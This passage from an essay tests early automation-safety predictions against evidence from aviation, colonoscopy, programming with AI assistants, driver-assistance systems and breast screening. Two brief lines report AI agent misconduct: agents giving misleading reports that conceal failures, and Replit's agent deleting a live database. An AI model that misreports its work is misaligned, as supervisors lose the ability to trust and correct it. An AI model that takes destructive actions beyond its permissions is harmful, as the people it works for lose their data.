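Most of the research on takeovers concerns physical systems, often in emergencies, and Vu and colleagues questioned how far such findings apply to office work. A programmer who takes over from an LLM assistant usually has minutes or hours and can nearly always stop to think, but still has to figure out how the program works.

The computer scientist Peter Naur made a similar point in 1985, two years after Bainbridge. He argued that programmers develop a theory of how their program works and why they built it that way, and that other people can't recover this theory from the code and documentation alone. Programmers had this problem with each other's work long before LLMs, so a fair test has to separate the effect of using an LLM from the ordinary difficulty of reading someone else's code.

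The agent's speed makes the problem worse. If an agent writes 2,000 lines in ten minutes and a careful reader can understand 400 lines an hour, the reader needs five hours to catch up and will be tempted to start fixing things much sooner. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find and fix even simple faults.

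Priyan Vaithilingam and colleagues (2022) watched 24 people program with and without GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant. Most preferred using it, but it didn't reliably help them finish more tasks or finish them sooner, partly because they had trouble understanding and debugging its code. Current tools make far fewer mistakes, so people have to step in less often, but the code is no more familiar to them when they do.

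An MIT experiment on essay writing provides similar evidence. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked people to write short essays and then quote a sentence from what they had just written. Fifteen of the 18 who had used ChatGPT had trouble doing so, compared with two of the 18 who had written unaided. This suggests that the ChatGPT users knew their own essays less well. But the researchers didn't test whether people could repair their essay's argument, which someone can do without remembering its wording.

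The most useful evidence on the other side comes from an experiment by Markus Borg and colleagues (2025) with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a program, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, other developers extended the resulting programs without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the earlier developers had used AI.

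This counts against the idea that AI-assisted code is harder to take over because of how it is written. It doesn't test the out-of-the-loop problem itself, because none of the developers in the second stage had written the code they received. To test it, researchers would have to ask some programmers to write a program and others to supervise an agent writing it, plant the same fault in both versions, and measure how long each group took to fix it.

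Unlike the Air France crew, programmers can also ask the assistant to explain its code or repair the fault. A correct explanation can save hours. But Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures. Programmers can guard against this by running the code and checking whether it behaves as the explanation implies.

Some agents do leave their supervisors only seconds to react. An agent with access to a live database can delete it before anyone has read the command, as Replit's agent did. Bainbridge's advice about fast failures applies here too. A permission setting that blocks the deletion, or a backup that reverses it, is more dependable than a person expected to intervene in time.

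### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who has been monitoring needs time to build a picture before taking over well (Bainbridge) | Existence | Partly borne out for drivers; untestable so far for LLM work |
| An operator who has to act quickly acts on minimum information (Bainbridge) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| Automatic control can hide a fault until it is hard to correct (Bainbridge) | Existence | Borne out |
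| More automation slows recovery from a failure (Endsley and Kiris) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| Drivers with less to do are caught "even more unaware" (Casner, Hutchins and Norman) | Existence | Borne out |
| Failures that develop within seconds need an automatic response (Bainbridge) | Remedy | Borne out for cars |

Bainbridge's claims about operators taking over without a current picture of the system get only partial credit because the evidence that isolates this problem comes from simulators. In real accidents, the problem is hard to separate from inattention, poor training and confusing instruments.

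Endsley and Kiris's claim has support from students and from drivers in simulators, but not yet from experts at work.

The Tempe and San Antonio crashes are the evidence for judging Casner and his colleagues' prediction. They show that drivers are caught unaware, but not how much more often this happens than in ordinary driving.

The last verdict is based mainly on how automatic emergency braking has performed in everyday driving. Volvo's simulations also support it, but Volvo was testing its own product.

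## Skills lost and skills never learned

The people who were slow to take over in driving simulators still knew how to drive, so extra time or a clearer display could have helped them. Neither would do much to help a supervisor who has forgotten how to do the job or never learned it.

Wiener and Curry predicted that automation would "probably" reduce people's skill at manual tasks they had once learned well. As of 1980, no investigation had attributed an accident to such a loss, so they relied on reports from airline trainers. The trainers had noticed weaker skills in copilots who had flown wide-body jets with advanced autopilots and were becoming senior enough to captain simpler aircraft. One training manager wrote that good first officers had become inactive or complacent after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. The airline had doubled the en-route training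 it gave them when they moved to the older Boeing 707. Wiener and Curry asked how quickly manual skills fade but didn't offer an answer, and they didn't predict how large the loss would be.

Bainbridge was more definite, writing that physical skills deteriorate without use, "particularly the refinements of gain and timing", meaning how far to move a control and when. She expected knowledge to fade too, because people can easily recall only what they use often. She also thought that people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, and that they retain little from classroom lessons alone. This explains why she reported a concern that later generations of operators would lack the skills of the first.

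### What airline pilots forget

An older experiment had suggested that some skills last much longer than others. In 1971, Robert Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. They were still good at scanning the instruments and moving the controls, but were significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of which steps they had completed. Wiener and Curry's prediction therefore concerned the kind of skill that seemed most likely to last.

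In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for the same difference in working pilots. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a full simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots could still fly by hand. While descending towards the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 10% of cases without the autopilot and 2% with it, a difference that could have been due to chance. They did worst after abandoning a landing, when they steered by hand while the computer controlled the throttles, and missed 12 of 32 speed targets. When they controlled both themselves, they missed only two of 32. Faded manual skill can't explain this, since flying entirely by hand requires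 more of it.

The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks. When they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

The researchers also blocked the speed sensors, as ice had done on Air France Flight 447. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 15 flew slowly enough to trigger the stall warning. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots triggered the warning at least four times.

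This is good evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in these skills, but weaker evidence that automation caused them. Casner and colleagues had no record of the pilots' earlier performance and no comparison group from less automated aircraft. All 16 pilots said they had practised beacon navigation thoroughly in their early training, so forgetting is the most likely explanation for those errors. Only 13 said the same about puzzling instrument readings, so some of the other three may never have learned to handle them.

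The pilots had also practised one kind of skill more than the other. Eleven flew without the autopilot at least sometimes to keep up their flying skills, but none practised beacon navigation. However, only two ever practised without the flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to steer, but most of the others still managed well without it in the simulator.

Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. The researchers suggested that pilots keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing. That may be right, but daydreaming in the simulator would probably have caused more errors that day even among pilots who had kept up their skills.

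Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann (2016) found more evidence of fading manual skill. They had 126 airline pilots fly a simulated approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely. This is consistent with the findings of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet or 10 knots. Their pilots could have lost some of Bainbridge's "refinements" without making errors that large.

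After investigating the 2013 crash at San Francisco, the NTSB recommended that the airline let its pilots fly by hand more often. But the pilot at the controls was still learning to fly the Boeing 777 and had misunderstood its automatic throttle, so the crash is not a clear example of a pilot losing a skill.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors find and remove adenomas during a colonoscopy, an examination with a camera on a flexible tube. The usual measure of how well they do this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer afterwards.

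*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The software switched on automatically on some dates and off on others, because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

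The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be quite small. The fall remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it occurred at all four centres.

Other things changed at the same time, which weakens the evidence. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors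 might have found fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel, which they could have used to test this, and no centres without AI for comparison.

The mix of patients also changed. The share of men rose, which should have raised the detection rate, but the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The researchers adjusted for age only by grouping patients as under 60 or 60 and over, and they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for the examination.

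The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. The two centres with the highest initial rates fell most, which may partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Regression would explain the overall fall only if the first three months were unusually good across the centres.

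Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors had become less motivated and focused without AI, which is closer to complacency than to forgetting. Patients would be no better off if this were the cause, but the remedy would differ, because a doctor who is looking less carefully doesn't need to relearn what an adenoma looks like.

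Most of the missed growths may have been less dangerous ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, but they are so rare that the study could have failed to detect a real difference.

### Taking the AI away in Norway

The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. To find out whether they had lost a skill, researchers would have to test them after permanently removing the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the percentage of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. The Polish study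 used a different measure, so the two sets of percentages aren't directly comparable.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the Polish effect might disappear after doctors stop using AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Polish colleagues had also described the Polish result as a source of hypotheses rather than a definite conclusion.

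The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they largely ignored its marks, they had little reason to lose any skill. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, and by the last phase they had been in the study for nearly two years on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss.

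A third study is closer to the Polish one because its doctors also worked both with and without AI over the same period. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists over three years. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates didn't change significantly. This counts against the idea that using AI for some examinations always erodes skill, though three years is again long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss.

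In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?* reported a literature search that found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. That study has still received far more attention than the results that point the other way. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, described the Polish study in detail two weeks after the Norwegian trial came out but didn't mention that trial.

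### Accountants after a decade of automation

The colonoscopy studies cover three months to a few years, but some people rely on automation for much longer. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. The system followed fixed rules and didn't use AI. Lenharo reports that by the time the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

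This is the clearest case of forgetting at work, because the accountants had to do without the system and the problem showed in their ordinary duties. It also fits Bainbridge's claim about knowledge better than her claim about physical skill. But it concerns one group of workers with no comparison group, and it can't show how common such forgetting is. Routine procedures are also fairly easy to relearn if someone has written them down, so the accountants may have struggled for some weeks without permanently losing the ability.

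### Learning with a language model

Anthropic ran a randomised trial to test whether using AI keeps people from learning new skills. In the trial, 52 software engineers had to complete a coding task with a programming library they didn't know. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant as well. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

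Everyone then took a quiz on what they had learned. Lenharo reports that the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code. Supervising a coding agent requires that skill, so people who learn to program with AI may be the least prepared to supervise it.

Because the researchers chose at random which engineers got the AI, the AI almost certainly caused the difference. But the quiz came straight after a single short task, so we don't know whether the AI group would have caught up the next time they used the library. Engineers who asked the assistant for explanations did much better on the quiz than those who just had it write the code. That may be because explanations help, or because people who ask for them are more eager to learn. The engineers failed to learn a new skill rather than losing one they already had,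 so their results don't answer the question in Lenharo's headline of whether AI is "ruining our skills".

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a larger experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils in Turkey. The pupils practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. They then sat an exam without help. During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as the group without AI.

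A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both chatbots were helping pupils learn. The pupils who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. The tutor's hints prevented most of the harm, but even a very large gain in practice scores produced no clear gain in the exam.

Results for medical trainees are less worrying. In a Norwegian trial, inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while they had AI. The researchers had expected that improvement to last, but once the trainees stopped using AI, they were not significantly better or worse than before. Three of the seven performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

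*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI performed better in their later independent work. But the study covered only six endoscopists and used existing records, so the doctors trained with AI may have differed from the others in talent or teaching. In a letter to the journal that had published the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov argued that trainees might learn to look for the AI's marks instead of for polyps, though no study of trainees has shown this so far.

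The difference between the programmers and the endoscopists may come from what the AI did for them. A trainee who sees a box around a polyp gets an example of what to look for, but still has to steer the camera and examine the bowel. An engineer who receives finished code can skip the exercise. Wiener and Curry thought beginners might learn a complex job faster if a machine handled some parts while they practised the others. None of these trials tested that, because the AI helped with the skill the learners were supposed to acquire.

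These experiments also provide little evidence about skill years later. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) reviewed early research on generative AI and thinking. They concluded that it had found short-term differences but hadn't established a lasting decline after people stopped using the tools. Researchers could test for long-term effects by following new programmers or doctors for several years and regularly testing them without AI.

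### When a lost skill stops mattering

People have given up many skills, such as taking shorthand, without regretting it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) reports a similar argument about surgery from Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at The MetroHealth System in Cleveland. Chehade had once worried that young surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic operations wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, "they don't need to open the belly", because surgeons can handle many of those complications with the newer techniques.

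Chehade is right that the value of a skill depends on the technology around it. But his example also shows that surgeons could safely lose a skill only after developing another way to deal with the complications. Until then, his worry was justified. Even now, they sometimes have to switch to open surgery, typically because of heavy bleeding or scar tissue. These operations tend to be difficult, so a surgeon who seldom opens an abdomen may have to do it for the patients who most need someone experienced. Bainbridge made the same point about operators, who take over when something has already gone wrong and therefore need more skill than usual.

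The argument is strongest when the tool almost never fails, when a failure leaves time to get help, and when nobody needs the old skill to check the tool's work. A calculator meets these conditions for most people. Beacon navigation is a harder case. The US Federal Aviation Administration has been closing many radio beacons but is keeping a reduced network in case satellite navigation fails. Most pilots will rarely need to navigate by beacon, but the network can only serve as a backup if they still know how to use it.

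Programmers meet the first two conditions more often than the third. Someone whose coding assistant goes offline can usually wait for it to come back, so losing the ability to write code quickly may not matter much. But if they can no longer diagnose errors, they can't judge the code the assistant produces when it is working. Better assistants make fewer errors, but the programmer still has to find the ones that remain.

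Hospitals could also accept some loss of unaided skill if AI helped enough patients. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If a clinic's rate rose by that much with AI and fell by 6 points when AI was unavailable, the clinic would find adenomas in more patients overall than before it adopted AI, as long as it used AI in at least 43% of examinations.

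But in Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had it, though that difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues pointed out that if using AI makes doctors worse on days without it, a trial that compares days with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. Their own data would have shown a gain of 2.9 points, even though the doctors were finding adenomas in fewer patients than before they had AI.

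In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same main title as the Polish paper, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". They suggested that doctors who spend less effort spotting polyps could spend more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. That would be a good trade, but the Polish researchers didn't measure whether it happened. Doctors who exposed more of the bowel would probably find more adenomas, but these doctors found fewer.

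### Practice without the machine

Wiener and Curry had noticed that many pilots regularly switched off the autopilot to keep up their skills. Trainers also asked copilots who were about to move to simpler aircraft to fly without the automatic systems first, and believed that this had solved the problem. Bainbridge wanted operators to control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. If managers found that idea laughable, she wrote, they would have to provide a simulator. A basic one would be enough to teach how the process behaves, but operators who needed fast and accurate reactions would have to train on a realistic one.

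Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison supports the idea, because the pilots who landed more often flew more precisely. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying, though with 16 pilots they could have missed one. Pilots who had sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings did no better when the instruments failed. The researchers suspected that airlines rehearse the same few failures, so pilots learn those instead of how to diagnose unfamiliar ones. They recommended more practice in navigation and diagnosis, since pilots who only practise steering may neglect the skills that fade most.

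Van de Sande and colleagues proposed that doctors have scheduled periods of work without AI, and that hospitals keep separate records of their performance with and without it. Separate records are clearly useful, because a hospital that records only assisted performance can't see a decline in unaided performance. But the Polish study casts doubt on the value of scheduled periods without AI. Its doctors worked unaided in 47% of the examinations counted after AI was introduced, far more than most hospitals would schedule, and their detection rate still fell. Either unaided practice doesn't prevent deskilling, or the fall had another cause, such as a heavier workload or less careful inspection. If the cause was less careful inspection, unaided days would help only if the doctors also made an effort to search as thoroughly as they used to.

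Learners need a different remedy because they have no earlier skill to maintain. Bastani's tutoring chatbot made pupils do more of the work themselves, and they did about as well in the exam as pupils without AI. A programming course could similarly let students use an assistant for routine work but require them to find and fix errors unaided. Someone would still have to test whether the students could find and fix errors a year later.

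### Scores

| Prediction | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Automation will probably reduce well-learned manual skill (Wiener and Curry) | Existence | Partly borne out |
| Fine control and timing are especially likely to fade (Bainbridge) | Condition | Partly borne out |
| People forget knowledge that automation stops them from using (Bainbridge) | Existence | Borne out |
| Later generations will lack the skills of the first supervisors (Bainbridge) | Existence | Partly borne out |
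| Thinking skills fade more than well-learned manual skills (Casner and colleagues) | Condition | Untestable so far |
| Regular hands-on practice maintains skill (Bainbridge) | Remedy | Partly borne out |

The two claims about manual skill get partial credit because the best evidence for them comes from simulators. The Polish study took place in real clinics, but it was about spotting growths rather than handling the instrument, and the Norwegian trial didn't find a similar loss.

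The accountants are enough to confirm that people forget unused knowledge, since an existence claim needs only clear cases.

The support for Bainbridge's claim about later generations comes from short experiments with engineers and pupils. The trainee endoscopists in Norway, studied for about two years on average, showed no clear sign of harm. Rinta-Kahila now makes a prediction similar to Bainbridge's about programmers, warning that the next generation may not understand the foundations of coding well without hands-on experience. It is too early to know whether this is right, because most people who learned to program with capable AI agents are still near the start of their careers.

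Casner and colleagues based their claim on pilots they had already tested, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with people who had practised both kinds of skill equally.

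## Predictions about overall safety and the human role

A pilot who is out of practice at flying by hand may still carry passengers more safely than a more practiced pilot did in 1980, if improvements in the aircraft outweigh the loss of skill. The early researchers made few predictions about this net effect on safety.

### The "point of optimality"

Wiener and Curry made the boldest prediction. In 1980, they suggested that automation in airliners "may have already passed the point of optimality", meaning that airliners might already have had too much of it.

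They didn't say how to recognise the best amount of automation. They wanted a flight to be comfortable, cheap, considerate of other aircraft and pleasant for the crew, as well as extremely unlikely to crash, and the best amount could differ for each goal. But they made the suggestion while questioning whether automation always makes the whole system safer, so it's fair to test their suggestion against the safety record.

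Wiener and Curry illustrated their worry with the Nord 262, a small airliner with two propellers. It had a device that detected a loss of engine power after takeoff and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag. This was supposed to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. On a flight from Los Angeles, a broken hose triggered the device although the right engine was working. The crew then shut down the left engine, making the mistake the device was meant to prevent, and the aircraft crashed into the Pacific. Wiener and Curry didn't say how many other crews the device had saved from that mistake, and without that number nobody can tell whether it made flying safer.

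### Why flying became safer

Airliners became much more automated after 1980, and flying became much safer. In 2024, Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra published estimates of the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight.

| Period | Passenger boardings per death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
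| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk fell by about 95% between the second period and the last. Automation can't be the only cause, because the risk had already halved between the first two periods, before flight management computers were common. Engines, weather forecasts, air traffic control and regulation also improved.

The clearest evidence that automation helped comes from devices that target one kind of accident. In the late 1990s, airlines began fitting ground proximity systems that warn the crew earlier by comparing the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain. Crashes into terrain had been among the deadliest accidents, and they became rare among aircraft with the new equipment. Airbus also reports fewer fatal losses of control per flight in aircraft whose computers stop the pilot from stalling. This evidence is weaker, because Airbus pioneered the technology and the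 newest aircraft often fly for airlines that can afford good training and maintenance.

Human factors research also contributed to the fall in deaths. After a NASA workshop in 1979 on accidents caused by poor teamwork, airlines began training crews to share information and challenge each other's mistakes. US regulators later made airline pilots practise recovering from full stalls, and in 2013 they encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Nobody has worked out how much of the fall came from automation and how much from training or redesign, and it may be impossible because the changes overlapped. Some of it probably happened because airlines listened to researchers' warnings.

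Automation also caused new accidents. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. Wiener and Curry had foreseen the general danger. They discussed the DC-9 crew who aborted a takeoff because of a false stall warning, and remarked that automating the decision would have left it to "some distant software designer". The last period in the table is still the safest, even though it includes both MAX crashes.

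The record is therefore evidence against the suggestion that airliners had passed the safest level of automation by 1980. Some devices may have done more harm than good, but later automation prevented whole classes of accident, and the new dangers it introduced did not reverse the overall improvement in safety.

### Cars that steer and cars that brake

Casner, Hutchins and Norman made a more careful forecast in 2016. They expected partly automated cars to have a new kind of accident "in significant numbers", but thought that reductions in other kinds might outweigh it.

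Norman had been more definite two years earlier. In a talk, *The Human Side of Automation* (2014), he called himself a fan of fully automated cars, which he expected to reduce accidents dramatically. He saw the danger in partial automation, which he thought would also reduce accidents and injuries overall, but with the remaining accidents "apt to be" big ones, involving many vehicles and a relatively high injury rate. Researchers in the field commonly expected fewer accidents. *A Human Factors Perspective on Automated Driving*, for example, lists fewer accidents from human error among the expected benefits of automated vehicles.

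To test these forecasts, researchers need to separate the effects of automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a crash is likely, from those of partial automation, which works continuously while it is on. Carmakers often sell the two together, but a buyer can get emergency braking without partial automation. A fair test of partial automation therefore compares cars that have both with cars that have only emergency braking and similar safety features.

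IIHS (2024) described two such tests, which used the same Nissan and BMW models. In the first, its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, analysed insurance claims. Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and partial automation brought no further reduction. Partial automation had no significant extra benefit in the BMWs either.

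Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then looked at police reports from 17 states. Nissan Rogues with partial automation had fewer crashes, but better headlights or different drivers probably explain much of the apparent benefit. Rogues with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without any crash avoidance features, and those that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. The added benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to use partial automation. Below 37 mph, the system doesn't keep the car centred unless there is a vehicle ahead to follow. The difference was also greatest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights.

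This is good evidence that the feature gave little or no extra protection in those cars. However, the cars were 5 to 11 years old, and the researchers didn't know whether the system had been on in any given crash.

A much larger study of newer cars comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and the US government. The study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

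The researchers didn't know how far each car had travelled, so they compared crashes that emergency braking should prevent, in which a car hit the vehicle ahead, with crashes it shouldn't affect, in which the car was hit from behind. Suppose cars without the system hit the vehicle ahead 100 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind. If cars with the system hit the vehicle ahead only 51 times for every 100 times they are hit from behind, the estimated reduction is 49%.

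| Equipment | Kind of crash | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle ahead | 49% fewer | 55% fewer | 42% fewer |
| Emergency braking for pedestrians | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 9% fewer (injury crashes only) | 8% fewer | 10% fewer |
| Lane departure warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5% fewer | 9% fewer | No clear effect |
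| The same, plus lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% fewer | 11% fewer | 12% fewer |

Adding lane centring, which steers continuously, to speed control makes a car partially automated. Cars with lane centring left the road about as often as cars whose systems acted only when the car drifted towards the edge of the lane. These results show no net harm from lane centring, and at most a small benefit.

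They could also hide a real effect, because PARTS knew which cars had lane centring but not which drivers were using it. If drivers used it for a tenth of their driving and it made them 20% more likely to leave the road during that time, the overall rate of road departures would rise by only 2%, which is too small a change for the study to detect reliably. Tesla, whose system has attracted the most attention, is not a member of the partnership.

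The reductions that Casner, Hutchins and Norman hoped for have happened, but the best-documented ones came from emergency braking. A car with both emergency braking and automated steering may well be safer than an older car with neither, but that isn't a reason to think the steering made it safer.

The same figures allow a rough check on Norman's idea that the remaining accidents would be worse. Emergency braking prevented a larger share of all front-to-rear crashes than of serious or fatal ones, so the remaining crashes were about 14% more likely to cause a serious or fatal injury. But they were about 12% less likely to cause at least a moderate injury. The study counted only two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes, so it can't show whether pile-ups became more common.

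### What companies report about their own cars

Tesla's figures look far better than these. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot and gave a US average of one per 702,000 miles. Taken at face value, these figures would make Autopilot about nine times as safe as ordinary driving.

The comparison is unfair in several ways. People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads. Tesla counts crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones. American cars are also older on average than Teslas, and often lack emergency braking.

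Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, showed how much differences in roads and drivers can affect crash comparisons. In earlier Tesla figures, cars on Autopilot appeared to crash 43% less often than Teslas that people were driving themselves. The advantage shrank to 10% when he adjusted for the type of road, and became an 11% disadvantage when he also adjusted for drivers' ages. Tesla had published only totals, so his adjustments were rough and don't show that Autopilot is dangerous, but they do show that the published figures can't establish whether it is safer.

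Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, makes a much more careful comparison. Its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 1,020 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 180 for its cars, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, it estimates a reduction of 95%, from about 58 to three.

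Waymo limits the crash figures for human drivers to similar kinds of road and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also publishes a list of the crashes it counts, which outside researchers can check against federal reports. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes to include the estimated 32% that people don't report to the police, but this adjustment is open to doubt because the true share may vary between cities. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars would still have had about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

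The difference is large enough to be hard to dismiss, even though the company produced the figures. But it is too early to compare deaths. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 million miles, so 271 million miles of average driving would produce only three or four. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so choosing a Waymo over a sober taxi driver would reduce a passenger's risk by less than the headline figures.

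These results support Norman's forecast about full automation, but they aren't evidence for or against his warnings about drivers who supervise a machine, because nobody in a Waymo is supposed to supervise it.

### Breast screening

Medical researchers can often test a net effect more directly, by randomly choosing which patients get the automation. The largest such test in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI program first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms and two read the high-scoring ones, and the program also marked suspicious areas for them.

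The most useful result is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next screening is due. Some grew quickly after the mammogram, while others were already visible on it and the radiologists missed them. If a program doesn't flag a cancer and this reassures the radiologist, as happened to the readers Taib and colleagues tested, the cancer is likely to be diagnosed later as an interval cancer. The number of interval cancers therefore reflects much of the harm that automation bias would cause.

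| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The two groups were almost the same size. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, though the uncertainty ranged from 35% fewer to 18% more, so AI-supported screening was at least close to the old method in how many cancers it missed. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings, with a similar rate of false alarms.

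It is less certain whether the AI saves lives. The AI group had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total, but random assignment makes it unlikely that those women really had so many more tumours. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared years later, when treatment might have been harder. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Telling the two apart will take longer follow-up, and only a much longer or larger study could measure the effect on deaths.

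In a German study of about 460,000 women, radiologists also found more cancers when they used AI (6.7 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it), and they did not recall more women for further tests. This evidence is weaker than the Swedish trial's because the radiologists chose when to use the program, but it comes from everyday practice at 12 screening sites.

### Why correct warnings can give the wrong total

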